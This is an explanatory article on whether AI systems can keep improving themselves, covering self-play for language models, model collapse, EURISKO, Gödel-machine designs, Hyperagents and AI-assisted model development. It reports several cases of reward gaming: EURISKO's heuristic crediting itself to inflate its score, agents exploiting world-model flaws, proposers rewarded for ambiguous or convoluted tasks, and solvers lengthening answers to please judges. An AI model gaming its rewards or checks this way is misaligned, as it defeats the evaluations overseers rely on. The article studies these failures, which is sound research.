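In August 2025 Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which turns a text description into a world that a user or an agent can move around in. It produces 24 images a second and keeps a world consistent for a few minutes. In November 2025 DeepMind placed SIMA 2, an agent that had learned mainly from commercial video games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent could follow instructions there and improve through practice while a Gemini model set tasks and estimated rewards. In February 2026 the driverless-car company Waymo presented a simulator based on Genie 3 for rehearsing situations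 that are rare on real roads.

Agents can also do much of their learning inside a world model. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play and then practised only in that model. It sometimes obtained diamonds in the real game, a task that takes a long series of steps.

These systems show that agents can train in generated worlds, but they don't measure how long new skills keep appearing. An agent may also learn to exploit the world model's mistakes. For example, if a door sometimes vanishes when the agent looks away, the agent may learn to look away to get through. The world model also generates only the environment, not goals, so another system still has to choose what the agent attempts and judge whether it succeeded.

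### What each method leaves fixed

| Method | Bottleneck it removed or eased | Main bottleneck it left |
|---|---|---|
| POET | fixed list of courses | few kinds of obstacle |
| Enhanced POET | handmade obstacles and measure of novelty | walking simulator, possibly network size |
| PAIRED and its successors | hand-set limits on difficulty | fixed task space, unreliable scores |
| XLand and AdA | narrow range of goals | fixed ingredients, network size |
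| OMNI | learnable but dull tasks | tasks the game allows |
| OMNI-EPIC | fixed set of environments | physics simulator, judge's taste |
| World models | handwritten simulator | accuracy, short memory, source of goals |

Computing power limits all of them. A full run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or roughly 216,000 core-hours, and it slowed down because harder courses needed more training. If each new task took 1% more training than the one before, the hundredth would take about 2.7 times as much as the first, and the thousandth about 21,000 times as much. A system with a fixed amount of computing power would slow almost to a halt, even with an endless supply of good tasks, unless its earlier skills reduced the training that later ones needed.

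## Can language models keep teaching themselves?

In OMNI-EPIC, language models invented tasks for a separate agent to learn. Since 2025, researchers have also let language models write their own exercises, attempt them and train on the results. If this worked indefinitely, people would no longer have to supply training problems. Most models trained this way improve for a few rounds, then stall or get worse.

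### Proposer, solver and verifier

These loops have a proposer that writes tasks, a solver that attempts them and a verifier that judges the attempts. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model is both proposer and solver, and the verifier is Python, which simply runs programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one part missing. If the program doubles a number and adds 1, the solver may have to predict the output for 5, find an input that gives 11, or work out the program from examples. A round has four steps:

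1. The proposer sees some earlier tasks and writes a different one.
2. Python runs the program to get the correct answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The solver attempts the task, and Python checks the answers.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters, using the rewards from both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate on the task, but nothing if p is 0 or 1. The proposer earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.5 for one that it gets right four times. Unlike learnability, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, the proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver rarely gets right.

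The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on standard mathematics and programming tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had collected, scored 48.6. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

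R-Zero, also from 2025, doesn't use Python. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse* that it starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn, keeping one fixed while the other learns. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is the smaller of s and 1 − s, minus a penalty if the question is worded like others in the same batch.

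For example, if five of ten attempts give 12, three give 15 and two give 20, then s is 0.5 and the proposer earns the maximum of 0.5. The solver then trains to answer 12. If the right answer is 15, it learns a mistake, and nothing in the loop will correct it.

### Questions that only look different

Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five iterations on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third iteration, then fell back to 42.9 by the fifth. A model twice the size peaked at 54.7 and fell only to 53.1.

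They blame two "diversity illusions", in which the questions look varied but teach the same few things. The first arises because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier iterations without a penalty. Another language model classified 71% of R-Zero's new questions as repeats of earlier ones at first, and 84% later on. The second arises because R-Zero compares questions by their wording. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about the wheels of different vehicles, but both may need the same calculation.

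Li and colleagues' modified method, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of all usable questions and penalizes new ones that are close to any single earlier question or to the collection as a whole. To compare the skills that questions require, it translates each question into a short program with neutral variable names, then measures how similar the programs are. About 30% of the solver's training data comes from the memory, to keep the solver from forgetting older skills. R-Diverse reached 52.6 at iteration 5, against 49.6 without the memory-based penalties and 50.5 without the comparison of skills. The judge still counted 53% of its later questions as repeats.

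Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tried a cruder remedy. They blocked a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, the pieces of text from which it builds a question, and changed the selection with every batch so that the proposer could no longer rely on a fixed template. After five iterations, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 with 25% of the tokens blocked, compared with 39.4 in the ordinary loop and 38.9 before any self-play. For a 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% raised the score slightly, from 38.3 to 39.3, but blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5.

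In the ordinary loop, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second iterations. Measures of repeated wording barely changed, so they would not have revealed it on their own. Blocking tokens did not solve the problem of wrong answers. In every version of the experiment, the share of the proposer's own answers that were correct fell from 56–81% in the first iteration to about 32–39% in the last.

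### What happens over fifteen rounds?

Five iterations are too few to show that a remedy lasts. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports runs of 15 rounds with six methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model. With all six, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and R-Diverse, the model's performance rose, levelled off and then declined. The table shows the model's results over an R-Zero run, tested on 500 problems it had not trained on, with eight attempts at each.

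| Round | Average success rate | Problems solved at least once | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 (peak) | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The model's solutions became less accurate and less varied. The loss of variety is a diversity collapse, in which a system's outputs narrow to a few repeated kinds.

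The paper's warning signal uses a second, much smaller language model, which trains on each round's questions and answers and then tries to predict the next round's. If the later material is no harder to predict than the earlier material, the later round has probably added nothing new. In the R-Zero run, this difference in difficulty reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. In all six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below this level raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3.

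This is useful for deciding when to stop, but it doesn't keep the loop going. The signal also measures unpredictability, so a proposer that started writing gibberish could seem to be producing something new. To continue past the plateau, the researchers added outside problems similar to the ones the solver was getting wrong, which raised their own method's mathematics average from 53.6 to 55.7.

### Three conditions for continued learning

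Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a self-play loop stalls when its data stops offering more to learn, however much data it produces. They measured this with epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

In one experiment, proposer models of different strengths wrote tasks of the three Absolute Zero types, and solvers of different sizes learned from them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure. Working out a program from examples involved much more of this structure than predicting outputs or finding inputs. As solvers got larger, measured epiplexity rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the largest solvers memorizing the tasks. In a second experiment, they tracked epiplexity during self-play.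 It fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive.

They propose three conditions for sustained progress:

- **Asymmetry between roles.** Writing and checking a task should be easier than solving it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, while recovering them from the product is hard. A model can then set tasks that it can't yet do reliably. When the solver improves, the proposer and verifier must improve too, or the tasks become too easy.
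- **Growing capacity.** The solver needs more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks become richer.
- **Outside information.** The system should look for documents or other sources that suit its current weaknesses, because a closed loop can only rework what the model already contains.

The first condition isn't met automatically. Dineen and colleagues trained the proposer and solver separately and found that training a model as a proposer did not make it better at solving problems. The second condition is harder to judge from these experiments. Beyond a certain size, bigger solvers had less to learn from the same tasks, so extra capacity probably helps only if the tasks also become richer.

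*When Updating Stops Being Learning* supports the third condition, but more outside material doesn't always help much. *SWE-growth* (2026) trained software agents through self-play based on 101, 400 or 1,000 outside tasks. The best scores on a program repair test were 32.0%, 32.6% and 33.3%, so about ten times as many tasks added only 1.3 points. On a test of work in a computer terminal, the scores were 17.5%, 17.7% and 16.1%.

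Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as diagnostic and did not build a system that meets all three conditions. They also warn that epiplexity is a new measure and that learnable structure may not be useful for the task at hand.

### Model collapse

In a simpler loop, each model trains on text produced by the previous one, with no proposer or verifier. Later models lose variety and accuracy, a result known as model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to it.

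When language models learn from text generated by earlier models, rare features of the text tend to disappear first. If a model uses a certain expression in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on such a sample is unlikely to use the expression, and later models can't easily recover it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this statistical error and describes two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the original data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. All three kinds of error build up from one generation to the next.

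Keeping the original human data can, in some settings, prevent model collapse, the decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds about one unit of error, so ten generations add about ten units. If all the earlier data stays in the pool, new data has less and less influence. The k-th generation adds 1/k² units, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 units.

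Language models are far more complicated, and researchers disagree about how well the result applies to them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh human data. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data can prevent collapse, but a small fixed share is not enough, and the amount needed is larger than earlier work implied. Researchers have not agreed on what percentage of human data would prevent collapse.

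With a verifier, the model no longer trains on whatever it happens to produce. Absolute Zero checks answers with Python, which can reject a common answer and accept a rare one. R-Zero instead uses a majority vote, which adds to the narrowing because it treats the most common answer as correct even when a rarer one is right.

### Models left to themselves

Some drift occurs without any training. In 2025 Anthropic let copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talk to each other with no particular task. Most conversations turned to consciousness, and many then moved on to mutual thanks and spiritual language. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that a system tends to reach from many different starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) applies the same idea to long conversations more generally.

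Fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model helpful and polite, may create some of these attractors. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), a fine-tuned model that wrote repeatedly about the computer scientist Grace Hopper produced only four kinds of description. When researchers changed the prompt to steer it away from one kind, it returned to it. The base model, which lacked this training, produced much more varied descriptions.

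A loop can also keep changing without improving. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions to improve them. About 30% of the distinct words were new each time, though the length settled at 200 to 300 words. GPT-4o described one revision as a "significant improvement", but it had mostly swapped adjectives and section labels. The rewriting had no measurable effect on the model's behaviour. This system never stops exploring if novelty is measured by new words, but it produces nothing new in what the model does.

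These experiments show what models tend to do without outside correction, but they could behave differently if given a definite task, a varied set of instructions or new information.

### Why board games are easier

The rules of Go and chess determine who won. Dineen and colleagues point out that a difficult position requires good play, and that an opponent can stay difficult only by getting better. But in ordinary language, a proposer can make a question difficult by making it ambiguous. The solver will then give inconsistent answers, and R-Zero will reward the proposer as it would for a good problem.

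Without an outside verifier, the solver also needs to be right often enough for its own judgments to help. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained models on logic puzzles using their own verification. The accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model barely improved, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while that of a 4-billion-parameter model rose by 31% relative to its starting level. The paper estimates that a model needs to start at about 30% accuracy on these puzzles for the useful signal to outweigh the noise.

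Creative writing and research plans often have no single right answer, so the verifier is usually another language model. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such judges on 150 examples designed to mislead them through length, formatting or tone. Without written criteria, the judges preferred the better answer 36–54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. With criteria, they preferred it 64–84% of the time. A solver that trains against a judge like this may learn to make its answers longer without improving them.

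Progress on open-ended tasks is still possible. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 37.7 to 44.8 over six iterations of self-play on tasks such as research reports, planning and creative writing. The gains in successive iterations were 2.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points. If the gains kept shrinking by about a third each time, all later iterations together would add less than one point.

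Python gives programming tasks a verifier almost as reliable as the rules of Go. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), three copies of a 4-billion-parameter model each trained on tasks they had written themselves, with answers supplied by a program interpreter. They were then tested on 889 questions that the original model had failed to answer correctly. The copies correctly answered 38, 31 and 34 of them after one generation, 60, 63 and 49 after two, and 67, 83 and 59 after three. All three improved with every generation, but three generations are weak evidence of what would happen over thirty.

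### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

The longest run with sustained gains is in mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 200 rounds to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model had 3,323 target theorems. For each target still unproved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the solver made eight attempts at both.

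A third copy of the model, the Guide, scored each invented theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The proposer's reward was this score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. Bailey and colleagues added the Guide because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Without the Guide, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted theorems, and over 80% of them eventually had conclusions joining several alternatives with "or". The solver could prove more of these theorems, but they helped it less with the targets.

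After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model proved in four attempts at each. This comparison favours the small model, because it trained on these same theorems and had about 1,600 attempts at each of the hardest. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is a fairer comparison. It never proved 1,346 of the theorems, and self-play proved almost a tenth of those, although the self-play run was about twice as long.

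Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the system would eventually level off at 67.1% of the targets, against 65.5% without the Guide. The Guide therefore had little effect on the number of proofs, even though it greatly improved the invented theorems. The curve's formula assumes a ceiling, so the fit can't show that one exists. Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

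There may be no such ceiling in principle if the system can choose its own targets. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) represent mathematics as a network of related theorems. They prove that if the network is well connected, a proposer that explores it by a suitable random walk can help a solver increase the number of proved theorems exponentially. The result depends on assumptions about what the solver can learn and how the proposer can explore the network.

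Bailey and colleagues found that their proposer needed outside targets. When they removed the targets from its instructions and the Guide's score from its reward, it still wrote many difficult theorems that the solver could learn to prove. But the solver proved no more of the targets than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning.

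## How far does a system get by rewriting its own code?

In the self-play systems, a language model changes its exercises and its parameters, but the training program stays as people wrote it. A system at the top of the ladder of changeable parts edits that program too. Researchers hope that each improvement will make later ones easier to find. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. Such a process is now called recursive self-improvement, and the first serious attempt at it began in 1976.

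### EURISKO

One attempt at a program that rewrites its own code grew out of AM, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that explored mathematics without a particular goal. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding and judging ideas. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to the primes, the numbers with only two divisors. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, AM began to run out of good ideas after about 200 discoveries. The share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and it spent time on concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Its heuristics were written for sets and worked poorly for numbers, and Lenat and Brown,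 in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, blame the decline on its failure to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

EURISKO was meant to fix this. It stores heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic can examine, change or combine others. AM had invented concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp, and many of the results were meaningful because Lisp is closely related to mathematics. Changing heuristics proved harder than expected, because similar changes to their code nearly always produced useless rules. A person had to redesign the search space before EURISKO could search it. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the solution, a new language that splits each heuristic into dozens of entries, such as its conditions and actions, so that a small change usually gives a meaningful variant.

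EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, and the program simulated about 10,000 battles and learned from them. Most human players brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the American championship in 1981. Several of the program's ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough crew. The organizers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with the help of general heuristics from the year before.

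Every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through EURISKO's results, deleted heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO depended on its user to judge what was worth keeping. The program's own ratings were easy to game. Johnson describes a heuristic that did nothing useful but kept rising in value because it found the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

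EURISKO found new heuristics, but not enough to keep going. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought the field might be too well explored for shallow methods. The program could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, but this "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to its poor grasp of programming and of learning.

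### The Gödel machine

EURISKO tried changes that looked promising. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, changes nothing until it has proved that the change will help. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher that runs beside it. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, all of the machine's code, the environment and the reward to be earned. It works through possible proofs, looking for one that establishes

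U(switch to the new program now) > U(keep the present program and go on searching)

where U is the expected future reward. Once it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The right-hand side includes the value of any better program that the searcher might find later, so a small improvement does not qualify if waiting would pay more. No part of the software is exempt, and the machine can replace even the proof searcher.

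The need for proofs makes this impractical. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. A tool that seems useful may confuse the agent if it was tuned for a different set-up. Its effect depends on how a large language model reacts to it, and no one knows how to derive that from axioms. Even when a proof exists, the number of candidate proofs to search grows exponentially with the proof's length. Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a limit in principle, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore have to pass over changes that would help.

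Schmidhuber had already tried a less demanding rule in the 1990s. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the success-story algorithm lets a system modify itself without proof, then undoes the modifications if rewards don't come in faster over the long term.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with testing, and adds an archive. It begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and replacing files. It then repeats four steps:

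1. **Parent selection.** The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. **Self-modification.** A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at programming tasks and proposes one general improvement. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. **Testing.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still do basic editing, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
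4. **Archiving.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the system's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The language models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the gains matters more than the scores.

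The changes behind these gains were ordinary software engineering. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while later ones could view chosen lines and replace specific text. The system also learned to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a language model pick the best result. Most of these improvements carried over to other settings. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5% against the original agent's 20%.

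Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, suggest why it worked. In the first, the original agent made all the modifications, so improved agents never did the editing. Scores rose early and then tapered off. In the second, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change held back every later version. The archive let the system recover from such setbacks. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents but served as stepping stones, as the dull images on Picbreeder did.

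People still wrote the step that proposes improvements, and the system could not change it. On SWE-bench, the instructions for this step include the hidden tests for the task under review. The agent doesn't see these tests when it attempts the task, and the gains on other benchmarks make it unlikely that leaked answers explain much of the improvement.

### Good programmers and good parents

An agent that solves many tasks does not necessarily produce good offspring. The selection rule makes some allowance for this by favouring agents that have rarely been tried. A later system by the same first author, Hyperagents, uses a similar rule in which the weight of an agent with score α and n working offspring is

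w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where m is the average of the three best scores. Suppose these scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so m is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.73 / 5, or about 0.15. One that scores 0.5 and has no offspring gets 0.5, so the system is more than three times as likely to choose it. But the rule only counts offspring, and ignores how well they did.

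The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores an agent by the pooled test results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two offspring solve 12 and 15, so the clade's success rate is 57 out of 180, or 32%. Agent B solves only 24, but its offspring solve 33 and 36, so its clade's rate is 93 out of 180, or 52%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule would favor A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually favor B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses by Thompson sampling, so it still sometimes picks clades with few results. Wang and colleagues reported that it produced better coding agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine in less computing time.

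### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at modifying itself because its test tasks and its self-modification are both programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would gain no skill at editing code. Hyperagents, published in March 2026 and revised in November, are meant to remove this restriction. Each hyperagent is a single Python program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can modify any part of the program, including itself. The meta agent begins with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code, and it can consult the archive and past results.

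On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained about as much, but it relied on a handwritten proposal step that their system does without. They also tried two tasks outside software editing. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted an AI paper. In reward design, it writes the scoring rule that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. During evolution the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The table shows median test scores over five runs of 100 rounds each.

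| System | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, original meta agent makes every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The full system did significantly better than either version with a part missing. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. Making the meta agent editable therefore saved people the work of adapting the system, but did not clearly produce better results than adapting it by hand. For comparison, an existing paper reviewer designed by people scored 0.630.

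The rise from 0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent improved at judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it did not put its answers in the required format. There are only two possible answers, so always giving the more common one would score at least 0.5. Much of the rise therefore came from learning the format, and only the part above about 0.5 has to reflect any judgment about papers.

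### Is it getting better at improving?

A system can improve many times without getting any better at improving. If a fixed procedure adds 2 points in every round, it adds 40 points in 20 rounds. If each round also makes the procedure 10% more effective, the gains are 2, 2.2, 2.42 and so on, which add up to about 115 points in 20 rounds. But if further gains also become 10% harder to find in each round, the two effects cancel and the score again rises by 2 points a round. The score alone may therefore not show whether the procedure has improved. To find out, one has to give an early and a late version of the procedure the same job.

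Zhang and colleagues did this with a task that was new to the system, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems on a four-level scale. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and reward design, stopped the meta agent from changing further, and let it create up to 50 new task agents. They then measured how much the best of these improved on the first.

| What they carried over | Median gain in grading accuracy |
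|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the procedure for making improvements had itself improved. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in a similar test.

The evolved meta agents had added ways to keep track of their work, such as a log of scores and a memory for conclusions. According to a memory entry from one run, generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review, at 63%, but too harsh, while generation 64 was better balanced. The entry included a proposal to combine the two. According to a later entry, generation 66 had overcorrected, accepting 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The next revision set stricter criteria for acceptance.

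The transfer test is weaker evidence of how much the meta agents had improved. The first task agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta agent that had learned to check the format could produce a large gain just by doing so. The advantage also almost disappeared in longer runs. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Earlier experience seems to have helped them improve sooner, but it is not clear that it helped them improve more.

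Progress was also slower from a strong starting point. Zhang and colleagues gave one of the experienced meta agents a grader that people had designed for this benchmark. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because it had become better at recognizing solutions that were partly or almost correct.

### What hyperagents could not change

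The language model, tasks, evaluation and number of rounds stayed fixed throughout. The rule for selecting parents was also fixed in the main experiments, but a separate experiment let the agents edit it, starting from random selection. In every run they soon rediscovered a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried options, then added more complicated adjustments. The average score over paper review and reward design was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with editable selection and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the experiment gave no evidence that the system could find a better rule than people had.

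Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluation may be responsible. The frozen language model may also be a cause, because although Python can express any program, the system tries only the programs that the model generates. Zhang and colleagues rightly state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The transfer test compares meta agents at only two stages, before and after evolution, whereas evidence of acceleration would require a series of generations, each better than the last at producing its successor.

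In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the same design to optimization, using a self-editing agent to design optimization algorithms that learn from experience. They report that within 100 rounds, the agent's algorithms beat the best human-designed ones on three types of problem. The scoring method was again fixed.

### AI that helps to build its successors

Hyperagents could not change their language model, but AI companies regularly replace theirs, and AI does a growing share of that work. Each model helps to produce the next, though people remain part of this larger loop. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its software, according to a May 2026 Anthropic essay cited in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026).

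Research requires deciding what to try and interpreting the results, as well as writing code. The essay argues that AI is already far along in carrying out research, but that people still have to choose which problems matter.

AI's share of the code also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose writing code once took up half of the researchers' time, and Claude now does 80% of it without taking any of their time. If everything else takes as long as before, the same research takes 60% of the time, so it goes only about 1.7 times as fast (1 / 0.6). The true effect could be larger if Claude also helps with other work, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its code. AI's share of the code also doesn't show whether each new model speeds up the development of the next by more than the last one did.

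Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished two processes that often go by the same name. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the standard or its method of improving, with nothing external to constrain it. Nearly all the papers are about bounded self-refinement, which Chen and colleagues consider an engineering success. Hyperagents fall between the two because they change their method of improving but not the standard.

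The survey's closest example of a closed loop is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks and four rounds, it chose data, launched training runs and decided which changes to keep, with no person involved. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, it detected that its internal test scores were reaching record highs while the external score did not change, and it began to penalize candidates for such highs. EURISKO had needed Lenat to make such corrections. But people still chose A-Evolve-Training's objective and search space.

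Both 2026 surveys identify evaluation as the main obstacle. Ren and colleagues trace the problem to EURISKO's dependence on its user, and Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best where a program can check the results. Research plans are much harder to check. In one test on 1,099 research proposals, twelve leading models consistently overestimated how sound the proposals were. Noticing that a whole line of research is no longer worth pursuing is harder still, and the survey found no benchmark for it. The survey dates from July and can cover only what companies publish.

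Even a system that judged research well might be held back by a shortage of computing power. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four AI companies for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can make up for such a shortage. If it can, AI researchers could speed up progress on existing chips. If it can't, ten times as many of them would mostly be waiting to use the same machines. One version of the model suggests that extra labour can make up for the shortage, but the other, which accounts for the growing size of the largest training runs, suggests that it can't.

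## Does the learner lose its ability to learn?

Good tasks and plenty of computing power don't help a learner that has stopped learning from them. Neural networks that train for a long time can forget old skills, lose the ability to learn new ones, or stop trying unlikely actions and so never discover which of them work.

### Forgetting

A network forgets because it uses the same parameters for all its tasks. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, and an old task needs w = 2 while a new one needs w = 3. Training on the new task moves w to 3 and makes the model's predictions for the old task wrong. A large network may well have settings that suit both tasks, but training on the new data alone does not favor those settings over others that suit only the new task.

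The usual remedy for forgetting is to keep training on old material, as R-Diverse does with its memory of earlier questions. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Freezing the parameters also prevents forgetting, but then the network can't learn anything new. Researchers call this conflict between keeping old knowledge and learning new things the stability-plasticity dilemma.

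### Loss of plasticity

A network can keep practising its old tasks and still get worse at learning new ones. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They drew pairs, such as cats and houses, from 1,000 kinds of object and trained a network to distinguish one pair after another. Each pair had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network had become worse at learning.

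On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which can only add up weighted pixel values, and some did worse.

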